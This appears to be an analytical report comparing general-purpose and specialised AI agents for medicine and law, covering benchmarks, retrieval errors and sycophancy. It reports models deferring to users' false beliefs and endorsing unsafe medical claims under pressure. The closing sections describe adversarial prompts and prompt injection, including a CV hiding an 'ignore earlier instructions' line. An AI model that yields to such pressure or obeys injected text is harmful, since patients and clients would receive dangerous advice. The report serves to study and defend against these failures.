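| Came out ahead | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

Both teams compared general-purpose models that could search the open web with products that draw on medical sources, so neither tested a general-purpose model on its own.

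Vishwanath and colleagues found the smallest gap between general-purpose models and specialised tools on MedQA, a set of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam. TechTarget reports scores of 97.4% for Gemini, 94.2% for GPT, 90.2% for Claude, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. Claude's lead over OpenEvidence was three questions out of 500. The gap was much wider on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well a model handles health conversations. GPT scored 88 out of 100 and Claude, the lowest-scoring general-purpose model, scored 77. OpenEvidence scored 62.6 and UpToDate 61.3.

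The journal's *Peer Review File* contains several objections to these tests. Both tests are public, so the general-purpose models may have met the questions and answers in training. OpenAI wrote HealthBench, and in the original version one OpenAI model graded the answers and another came first. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a majority vote of the three models they were testing, and acknowledged that this could still bias the grading.

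A better test for contamination used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had put to its internal GPT service. The questions had never been public, so no model could have trained on them. Twelve clinicians scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had produced them, and three clinicians scored each answer. The general-purpose models averaged 3.62 (Gemini), 3.54 (GPT) and 3.52 (Claude), while the clinical products averaged 3.24 (OpenEvidence) and 3.17 (UpToDate). Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, averaged 3.27. Clinicians often gave the same answer different scores, but usually only one point apart, and all 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the two clinical products. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the general-purpose models' lead.

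The lead may not reflect fewer errors. The clinicians also flagged harmful content and hallucinations, and the six systems did not differ significantly on those flags. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, told Spichak that overall ratings like these favour general-purpose models because those models are more fluent.

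UpToDate also declined 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models. If the clinicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers it did give would average about 3.68, slightly above Gemini's overall score. They may have marked refusals less harshly, especially for safety, which would lower that estimate. But a product that declines often can score lower on average without giving more wrong answers.

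Feng and colleagues showed physicians two answers to a question in their specialty, without naming the systems, and asked which was better on each of five qualities. They report a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, the win difference was +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence's largest advantage, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources.

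A win difference measures which answer physicians preferred, not how often either answer was wrong. An answer could win on accuracy by seeming more precise, even if both were correct. The median physician took 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on all five qualities, which leaves little time to look anything up. Length also affected the ratings. Every system had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons.

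### Why the results differ

Each team took its real questions from people who were already using the kind of system that performed better in its study. Clinicians at NYU Langone had chosen a GPT service, and the physicians in the other study had chosen OpenEvidence. People tend to ask a tool the questions they expect it to handle well. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. Each set of questions therefore probably favoured the kind of system it was first put to.

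Both teams also used HealthBench and still disagreed, so the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation. On those questions, OpenEvidence trailed every general-purpose model by at least 14 points when AI models graded the answers. When physicians compared the answers in the later study, its win difference for accuracy was +14.1 points. The model versions and the selection of questions differed too, but the method of judging is a likely cause. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The three models' combined ranking had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking (−0.067), although the models generally agreed on which system was best. This weakens the HealthBench result of Vishwanath and colleagues more than the result from their own clinicians.

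The studies also differed in how they accessed the clinical products. Vishwanath and colleagues typed their questions into the products' websites because neither product had a public API, whereas Feng and colleagues had access to an OpenEvidence API. A website can add hidden instructions or shorten answers, so one reviewer objected that the differences couldn't be attributed cleanly to specialisation. Vishwanath and colleagues also collected some of OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025, five months before those of the general-purpose models. The website is arguably the fairer test for a hospital deciding whether to buy the product, since its doctors would use the website, but it is a poor test of the underlying model.

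OpenEvidence demanded that Nature Medicine retract the article, citing "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and flawed methods. It alleged that the researchers had asked for API access to power a competing product and published the paper after the company refused. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone, one of the researchers, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the hospital's and journal's policies required. He declined to comment further. The allegation remains unresolved. If true, it would not change the scores given by clinicians who didn't know which system they were scoring, but a conflict of interest could have influenced the choice of questions and scoring criteria.

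OpenEvidence was more involved in the study that it won. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, but it supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It began emailing them on June 16, four days after the Nature Medicine article appeared. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and they may not be typical. The authors limited the company's influence by fixing their analysis in advance and publishing the questions, answers and ratings for others to check. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin.

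Neither study supports the premise that a better base model is available. Vishwanath and colleagues report that the specialised products are no improvement on general-purpose models. Feng and colleagues report that OpenEvidence gives better answers, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the advantage comes from its base model. Feng and colleagues attribute the advantage to engineering for a particular group of users, and note that they did little to adapt the general-purpose models to clinical questions. Both studies are too small to measure error rates as low as the example hospital needs.

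### What a product adds to the same model

The cleanest way to measure what a product contributes is to run the same model with and without it. Microsoft did this in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) with MAI-DxO, software that has a general-purpose model play several roles to debate the possible diagnoses and whether the next test is worth its price. The model received a short description of a patient and could ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 model alone was right in 78.6% of cases, at an estimated testing cost of $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO, o3 was right in 79.9% of cases at $2,397 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184.

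At roughly equal cost, the share of wrong diagnoses fell from 21.4% to 14.5%, a reduction of about a third. The average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points, so some other models must have gained more than o3. The base model stayed the same throughout, so this is evidence that a general-purpose model can be a good base for a specialised product. The same reduction would cut the example hospital's wrong answers from 10,000 to about 6,800 a year, still far above its limit of ten.

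Microsoft published a larger study in Science in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the MAI-DxO system was right in 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. These results matter most for the other half of the premise, that an organisation might do better with no agent at all, because physicians working without the system did much worse than it did in these simulations.

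The results are weaker evidence about ordinary practice, where a generalist would refer many of the journal's cases to a specialist. The emergency cases were also selected. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), they came from a collection of 488 patients whom hospitals had admitted from emergency departments with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. The collection leaves out anyone sent straight to intensive care. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, which suggests that some diagnoses counted as errors in unreviewed cases, by either side, may have been correct. If MAI-DxO asked for a test result that a patient's file didn't contain, the software running the simulation could make one up. Microsoft has announced a study with real patients in Boston.

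A smaller study, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), directly compared Doctorina with several general-purpose models on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Doctorina is a medical consultation service that coordinates several language-model components. Six of the study's nine authors work for Doctorina's maker.

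| | Correct main diagnosis | Score for tests ordered | Score for initial treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Doctorina's lead over Kimi K3 in diagnosis was within the margin of error, and it scored about the same as Claude Opus 5 on tests and treatment. When Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina a second time, it scored 8.3 points below Opus on treatment, a difference too large to put down to chance. In diagnosis, the general-purpose models differed by 12 points, while Doctorina beat the best of them by only 3.3. On these cases, a clinic would have gained more by choosing the right general-purpose model than by switching from the best one to Doctorina.

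### Legal research tools

The most direct comparison in law found similar overall scores for specialised tools and a general-purpose one. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, put 200 research questions from large American law firms to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. In *VLAIR*, published that October, the four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

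ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products scored an average of six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources. When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular ruling, it often included a warning to that effect but still answered from its training data, so a lawyer who read only the answer would miss the warning.

The lawyers received fewer scores of zero than the AI products, although their average was lower. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost marks for short answers that left out parts of the expected response. For a high-stakes question, an incomplete answer is usually less dangerous than a completely wrong one, so a ranking by average score may understate how well the lawyers did. The sample of products was also partly self-selected, because vendors could withdraw before publication and some that had signed up for legal research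 in an earlier Vals study chose not to take part. At least one participant is a Vals customer.

Older results look much worse for general-purpose models. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and contrasts this with a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. The two figures come from separate studies, and the general-purpose models had no documents to work from. By the time of the Vals study, ChatGPT could search the web, and it matched the legal products for accuracy. Retrieval therefore probably explains much of the earlier gap, rather than anything specific to legal models.

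Demir also cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models that found no consistent decline in false citations. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

One public tracker, which Demir cites, lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of them, somebody cited a real authority for a point that it doesn't support. In its 2025 study, Vals AI put the number of known cases at just over 370. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, and both wider use and closer checking would raise the total. They also don't show that specialised products avoid the problem. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

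The medical and legal results do not necessarily apply to finance, where many of the facts an agent needs, such as current prices, change too quickly to be learned in training.

### How retrieval removes some errors and introduces others

Most of these products rely on retrieval. A model given the relevant page doesn't have to recall a fact that appeared only once in its training text, or one that changed after training ended. The reader also gets a source to check. But retrieval adds steps, and each can fail. The search can miss the right document or return one that looks right but isn't, and the model can misuse the right document.

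Demir tested what models do when the right source is missing. The test uses passages from American court opinions in which a judge cites an earlier case, and the model must choose what that case decided from a list of real rulings. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". Six general-purpose models still picked a ruling in between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model) of those passages. Most of the six were their makers' cheaper models, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest setting above none, so the strongest models may well do better.

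Demir also tested "decision models", which are language models adapted to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They specialise in a type of task rather than a field. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a ruling in 30% of the passages that had no correct one. It also rejected the correct ruling in 26% of the passages that had one, while every general-purpose model did so in under 8%. Compared with Gemini, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong citations but rejected at least 660 more correct ones. Jev is therefore preferable only if a wrong citation does more harm than about five unnecessary lookups, which it probably does in a court filing.

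A source can also be genuine and on the right subject but not apply to the case. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An agent could cite a federal rule that sets a 30-day deadline for civil appeals, but the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who trusted the 30-day answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file. The same can happen in a hospital if a search for a child's drug dose returns the guideline for adults.

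A model can give an unfaithful answer even when it has the right passage. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (2026) tested LLaMA-70B-Instruct on medical questions, supplying the textbook paragraph that contained each answer. In 19.7% of its answers, the model still included something that the paragraph didn't support. This model is of an older generation, so the figure probably overstates the problem for current ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that one reason for such failures may be that a model struggles to reconcile what it reads with what it learned in training.

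The choice of search method can matter as much as the choice of model. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined two search methods with four models and asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a national civil code. BM25 looks for matching words, and E5 looks for similar meaning. The table gives the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence didn't support:

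| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

Switching from BM25 to E5 made GPT-5 worse on both sets of laws and GPT-4 better on both. A hospital that replaced its base model would therefore have to test its search method again, even if it changed nothing else. Apart from GPT-5, the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

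Not all of these unsupported claims were false. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 contradicted the evidence in 10.7% of its answers with BM25 and 5.3% with E5, even though its answers with E5 contained more unsupported claims overall. This breakdown calls for caution because, for several systems, Das and colleagues report more answers with contradictions than answers with any unsupported claim, which their definitions should make impossible.

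Suppose the example hospital's search finds the right passage for 98% of its 100,000 questions a year and fails on the other 2,000. When no ruling was correct, Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked one 38% of the time. If the hospital's model gave wrong answers at that rate when the search failed, the agent would release 760 a year, or 76 times the limit of ten, even if it never misread a passage. To stay within the limit, the search could fail on no more than 26 questions a year. Demir chose replacement rulings that resembled the correct ones, which makes the test harder than one in which the search returns nothing relevant. But search engines are designed to return the closest match they can find, so they often fail by returning a plausible wrong document.

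## Manipulation by the person asking

An agent can find the right passage, read it correctly and give the right answer, then drop it because the user objects. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a patient's record shows a blood test result of 4.2 mmol/L. When the user insists that it is 6.2, the model agrees and recommends calcium gluconate, a treatment the real result doesn't call for. In the paper's tests, a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, small enough for most hospitals to run, gave in during 570 of 600 conversations in which the user kept pressing.

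A model can be manipulated in several ways. It can adopt a user's mistaken belief, such as a patient's wrong guess at a diagnosis. It can accept a false premise or an invented detail, for instance by comparing the safety of two "different" drugs that are the same one. It can give in to repeated objections that add nothing new. It can also break its operator's rules when someone deliberately tries to make it do so. Only the last of these requires bad intent, and a confused patient or a tired doctor can cause the others by accident. Researchers call many of these failures sycophancy, meaning that the model puts agreement with the user above accuracy.

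### Being persuaded and being manipulated

A model that never changed its answer could not be manipulated into a wrong one, but it would also ignore a clinician who had spotted a mistake. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures two rates. "Unsupported yielding" is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user objects without adding information. "Rational updating" is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when given relevant evidence. A good agent has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses "stubbornness" for the opposite of sycophancy, when a model keeps its original answer even though the material it was given supports another.

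Suppose the example hospital's agent states the guideline's standard dose of a blood thinner, and a clinician replies that the dose is too high. If the clinician points to this morning's blood test, which shows failing kidneys, and the guideline lists a lower dose for such patients, the agent should change its answer. If the clinician has confused the drug with a similar one and offers no reason, the agent should keep its answer and show the guideline passage it used.

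The harder case is a clinician who is right but gives no reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, an agent that gave in to this clinician would be right by luck. It would also give in to the confused colleague, because the two messages could be identical. The sensible response to both is to check the patient's record and the guideline again. The agent will find the blood test if the clinician is right, and if it finds nothing, it can explain why it is keeping its answer.

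### Why models give way

Post-training rewards models for agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong, because human raters and the automated raters that imitate them give higher marks to replies that affirm the user. Training a model to follow instructions also encourages agreement. For example, a model that simply follows the instruction "Explain why this drug is safer than that one" accepts the premise that the first drug is safer.

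A model also can't verify who is typing. "I'm the ward pharmacist" is the same text whether or not it is true. The surrounding software can solve part of this problem by giving the model the staff member's role, as it does at Saint-Luc. But a role doesn't show that the guideline a pharmacist cites exists, or that it contains what the pharmacist remembers.

Shapira and colleagues tested how the claimed source of a statement affects two current models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a statement in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the statement more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. Most models shifted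 towards the wrong option nearly as much when a user said that a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool itself returned it. A clinician who cites a misremembered guideline may therefore mislead a model more than one who just insists on the wrong answer.

The same experiment casts some doubt on the idea that models are trying to please the user. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and this made little difference. They conclude that sycophancy is mostly a general habit of updating on whatever appears in the conversation, with too much weight given to what the user says. Approval training could still be the cause, since a habit learned from approval could persist even when the user won't see the answer. Their conclusion suggests that the habit will be hard to remove without also making models less responsive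 to good evidence.

### Mistaken beliefs and repeated objections

The most informative recent medical test comes from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026). Nine models each read 1,391 cases, rewritten in the patient's voice, and listed their top five diagnoses. Another model then played the patient and argued for a particular diagnosis over three more turns, without adding clinical information. When that diagnosis was wrong, it ranged from a close alternative to an invented disease. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative.

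| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient proposed a close alternative | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

MedGemma and Gemma share an underlying model, so this is close to the comparison that the studies of medical hallucination lacked. Medical training made the model considerably less deferential. But the two general-purpose models at the top of the table, which power the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, did better than MedGemma.

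Many of the changes were to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the close alternative in only 10.7% of conversations, so most of its changes were to a third diagnosis. A patient who voiced doubt without naming any disease caused a change in 65.0% of conversations on average, more than most of the patients who named one. Some of the original diagnoses were wrong, so a change wasn't necessarily for the worse. On the exam-style cases, however, the two commercial models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy when the patient pressed for a close alternative. Manoranjan and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the results worse.

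Models endorse unsafe beliefs more often when a user keeps pressing. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses 600 scripted conversations in which a user holds an unsafe belief, for example that alarming symptoms don't need a doctor, and defends it over five turns. A physician checked the safe answer for every case. Across 20 model configurations, models endorsed the unsafe belief in 5.9% of replies at the first turn, 58.5% after the user appealed to personal experience, and 75.7% at the last turn, when the user demanded agreement. GPT-5.4-Mini did best overall but still endorsed the belief at least once in half of its conversations. The AI model that scored the replies counted any support for the belief as unsafe, even alongside warnings. Most of the models tested were small or open, so the averages are weak evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

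In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models for care that guidelines don't support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never agreed in 75 encounters. GPT-5 agreed in 17.3% of encounters, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each agreed in 46.7%. A plausible reason Claude models resisted pressure here but not in the diagnosis test is that a guideline gives them a clear rule to follow, while a diagnosis from a written description is often uncertain.

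Objections can also help, because they prompt a model to reconsider its mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *k* the share of right answers the model then abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy is

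(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

so objections help only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). When Qwen3-4B could use at most 96 tokens to reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6% of its right answers, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Limiting the length of replies could therefore remove much of the benefit of a challenge.

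The example hospital's agent starts at 90% accuracy, above the 76% break-even point that these rates imply. If staff challenged every answer, the agent would correct 4,320 wrong answers a year and abandon 12,240 right ones. But clinicians don't object at random. If they were three times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one, the agent would correct slightly more wrong answers than it abandoned right ones. Even without reasons, an expert's objection is some evidence of an error, and how much weight it deserves depends on how often that expert is right to object.

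### False premises and invented details

In the best-known experiment on false premises, *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for misinformation that treated a generic drug and its brand-name version as different medicines, much like asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Earlier work had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, Llama3-8B with 47 and Llama3-70B with 29. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, so the result is good evidence of deference to the user, although only for models from 2023 and 2024.

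Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted a fabricated detail in clinical cases and recorded whether language models elaborated on it (*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*). The models did so in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Omar's group published a larger study in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026, with 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that this larger study found existing safety filters could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones phrased in familiar clinical language.

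A test on somewhat newer models gives lower figures, partly because it counts only serious errors. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o. Forty-five questions mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as an invented brace system. Of the answers to those questions, 26.7% contained an error that could change treatment, compared with 1.8% of answers to the other questions. The gap is less striking than it looks, because the main type of serious error, inventing a treatment protocol, could be scored only on questions with an invented element. Even so, more than a quarter of the answers to those questions could have misled a clinician.

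In law, the person asking often cannot notice a bad premise. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve someone without a lawyer. Suppose a tenant believes that a broken boiler entitles them to stop paying rent at once, and asks an agent to draft a letter telling the landlord so. Where the law requires formal notice first, or payment into a separate account, even a well-written letter could contribute to the tenant losing their home. A lawyer would question the premise before writing anything. Lou and Shin think that a model building its answer on the user's mistaken premise is probably both the most likely failure and the most worrying. They argue for this but did not measure it, since their small experiment tested only typing errors and irrelevant padding.

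### Whether the tests resemble real conversations

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used prompts a clinician could plausibly write in routine work. They classed the drug-name study and the planted-detail study as implausible because of "intentional misrepresentation". Under their rules, a false statement is plausible if it could arise from a patient's faulty memory or a careless handover and the user is seeking clarification, but implausible if the prompt is meant to mislead the model.

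This is a fair objection to treating the results as failure rates for everyday use. Hardly any real questions contain an invented disease, so a rate of 50% to 82% on cases that all contain a fabrication is a poor guide to how often models fail in an ordinary clinic. The objection is weaker against the finding that models defer, because the model receives the same words whatever the user intends. As Chen and colleagues point out, someone who doesn't know that acetaminophen is Tylenol could ask the question they tested in good faith.

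The review covers studies up to September 2025, and some later tests are closer to real use. Joy and Farhan based their scenarios on patterns in actual health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, though Manoranjan and colleagues concede that their own simulated patients use clinical terms that few laypeople would know. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found a false premise in about 13. The share may be higher in medicine and law, where laypeople know less.

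### Deliberate attempts to break the rules

Some users try to mislead the model. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models real patient notes with malicious instructions. GPT-4o's rate of recommending vaccines fell from 88% to 6%, and its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to 61%. GPT-4o was no more resistant than the older GPT-4. But the malicious instructions replaced the normal ones. A user of a finished product would also have to overcome the operator's instructions, so these figures don't show how often such a user would succeed.

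More recent evidence supports this. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026, reports that all seven models it tested for medical disinformation were substantially vulnerable. The manipulation of Doctronic's medical chatbot shows that finished products can fail too. The risk depends on who has access. Hospital staff have little reason to trick their own agent into giving a dangerous dose, but some users of a public service that can renew prescriptions have an obvious motive.

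### Whether a model trained to please can give expert advice

Critics can use all this to argue against the base model itself. They can say that expert advice is most valuable when the person asking is wrong, but training on approval rewards agreement in those cases, and the people who most need correcting are the least able to notice that they haven't been corrected. Manoranjan and colleagues describe an elderly man with leukaemia who refused his oncologist's treatment because an AI had reinforced his false belief that he had a rare complication. By the time he relented, it was too late. On this view, giving the model more medical knowledge won't help, because it already has the knowledge but agrees with the user anyway.

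Approval training does put pressure on models to agree, but the outcome is less uniform than the argument implies. In the same emergency-care test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 held firm in all 75 encounters, while some other general-purpose models agreed almost half the time or more. This is evidence against the claim that approval training makes every such model unsuitable.

Instructions also help, but unevenly. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o that it could refuse and reminded it to recall the relevant facts, it rejected 94% of the illogical drug requests, up from none. Omar and colleagues found that a cautionary prompt reduced the rate at which GPT-4o elaborated on fabricated details from 53% to 23%. In the five-turn conversations, an explicit instruction against sycophancy lowered the share of unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%, but 78% of conversations still contained at least one. Lee's instruction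 to Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference.

Stronger measures tend to have a cost, which several of these studies measured:

| Measure | Improvement | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical drug requests | Refused 100% of illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12% | Refused 5 of 20 valid requests |
| Training Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure | Yielding on fact-checking questions fell by 32.9 points | Correction of wrong answers when given valid evidence fell by 53.7 points |
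| Having Gemini 3 Flash check the premises of cancer questions | Caught 93% of false premises | Rejected 67% of true premises |

Chen and colleagues consider the fine-tuned model well balanced because it explained its refusals and its scores on general tests hardly changed. A pharmacist would probably disagree, since the model turned down one valid request in four, although 20 requests are too few to give a reliable rate. The premise check would be even worse, because if 13 of every 100 premises were false, it would catch 12 of them but wrongly reject 58 of the 87 true ones. Wang and colleagues found that, with a realistic mix of questions, simply asking the model to answer gave better overall results than any of the methods designed to catch false premises.

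Training a model to resist pressure often makes it less responsive to evidence too, but not always. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues on four small open models, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in 9 of those 12 it also weakened the response to evidence. Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues tested models on a mix of questions they had first got right and questions they had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. But when the same suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus still accepted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. A hospital that tested only for sycophancy would choose Opus, and might then find that it ignored a clinician's valid correction.

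Suppose that staff at the example hospital wrongly dispute 1% of the agent's 90,000 correct answers each year, which is 900 disputes. Even if the agent made no other mistakes, it could give way in only ten of them, or 1.1%, without exceeding the hospital's limit. A model that never gave way in 75 test encounters could still have a true rate of up to 4.9%, so no test of that size could show that a model was firm enough. Some of the resulting harm would have happened without the agent, because a clinician who disputes a correct dose already believes in a wrong one. But an agent that gives way misses a chance to catch the mistake, and may make the clinician more confident in going ahead.

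## Instructions hidden in the material the agent reads

An attacker can choose the answer a clinician gets from the hospital's agent just by getting text into something the agent reads, such as a referral letter, a form the patient filled in, or a web page that a search returns. Some of this material comes from outside the hospital. The Saint-Luc assistant, for example, can read discharge letters from a regional network.

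### How a document comes to act as an instruction

Before each answer, the agent's software joins the operator's rules, the clinician's question and the retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, which is the same whether the token came from the hospital's rules or a stranger's letter. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) compared collections of operators' instructions with ordinary users' messages. They found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also appeared in the messages, depending on the model family.

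The model then combines information from across the sequence. In a simplified version of the paper's notation, what reaches the point where the model is about to write its next word is

Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ (over trusted tokens) + Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ (over untrusted tokens)

Here *v*ⱼ is the information carried by token *j*, and *α*ⱼ is the weight the model gives it. The model adds the two sums, and no rule inside it makes the first override the second. The weights in the second sum can't all be zero, because then the agent couldn't use the letter.

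Developers put markers between the parts of a prompt, but the markers are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them. Software can strip out the imitations, but even a genuine marker only shows where a document begins. The model learns in training to treat what follows as data, and wording in the document may overcome that tendency.

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the applicant for interview. The model then has two requests and no built-in way to determine which one to follow.

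### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security specialists often liken this to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose a hospital website looks up patients by surname, and its code pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a surname followed by a command of their own may get the database to run that command too. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with a blank in it and supply the surname separately. The database treats anything in the blank as a value and never runs it as a command, however it is worded.

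David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because a prompt, unlike a parameterised query, has no blank reserved for data. Developers can label a passage as data, train the model to give it less authority, or try to detect attacks, but each of these adds a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that has none. A security team that expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may install something that resembles one and look no further. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of data leaks had led to better defaults. The NCSC worries that prompt injection will bring a similar wave of breaches, possibly with no complete fix to follow.

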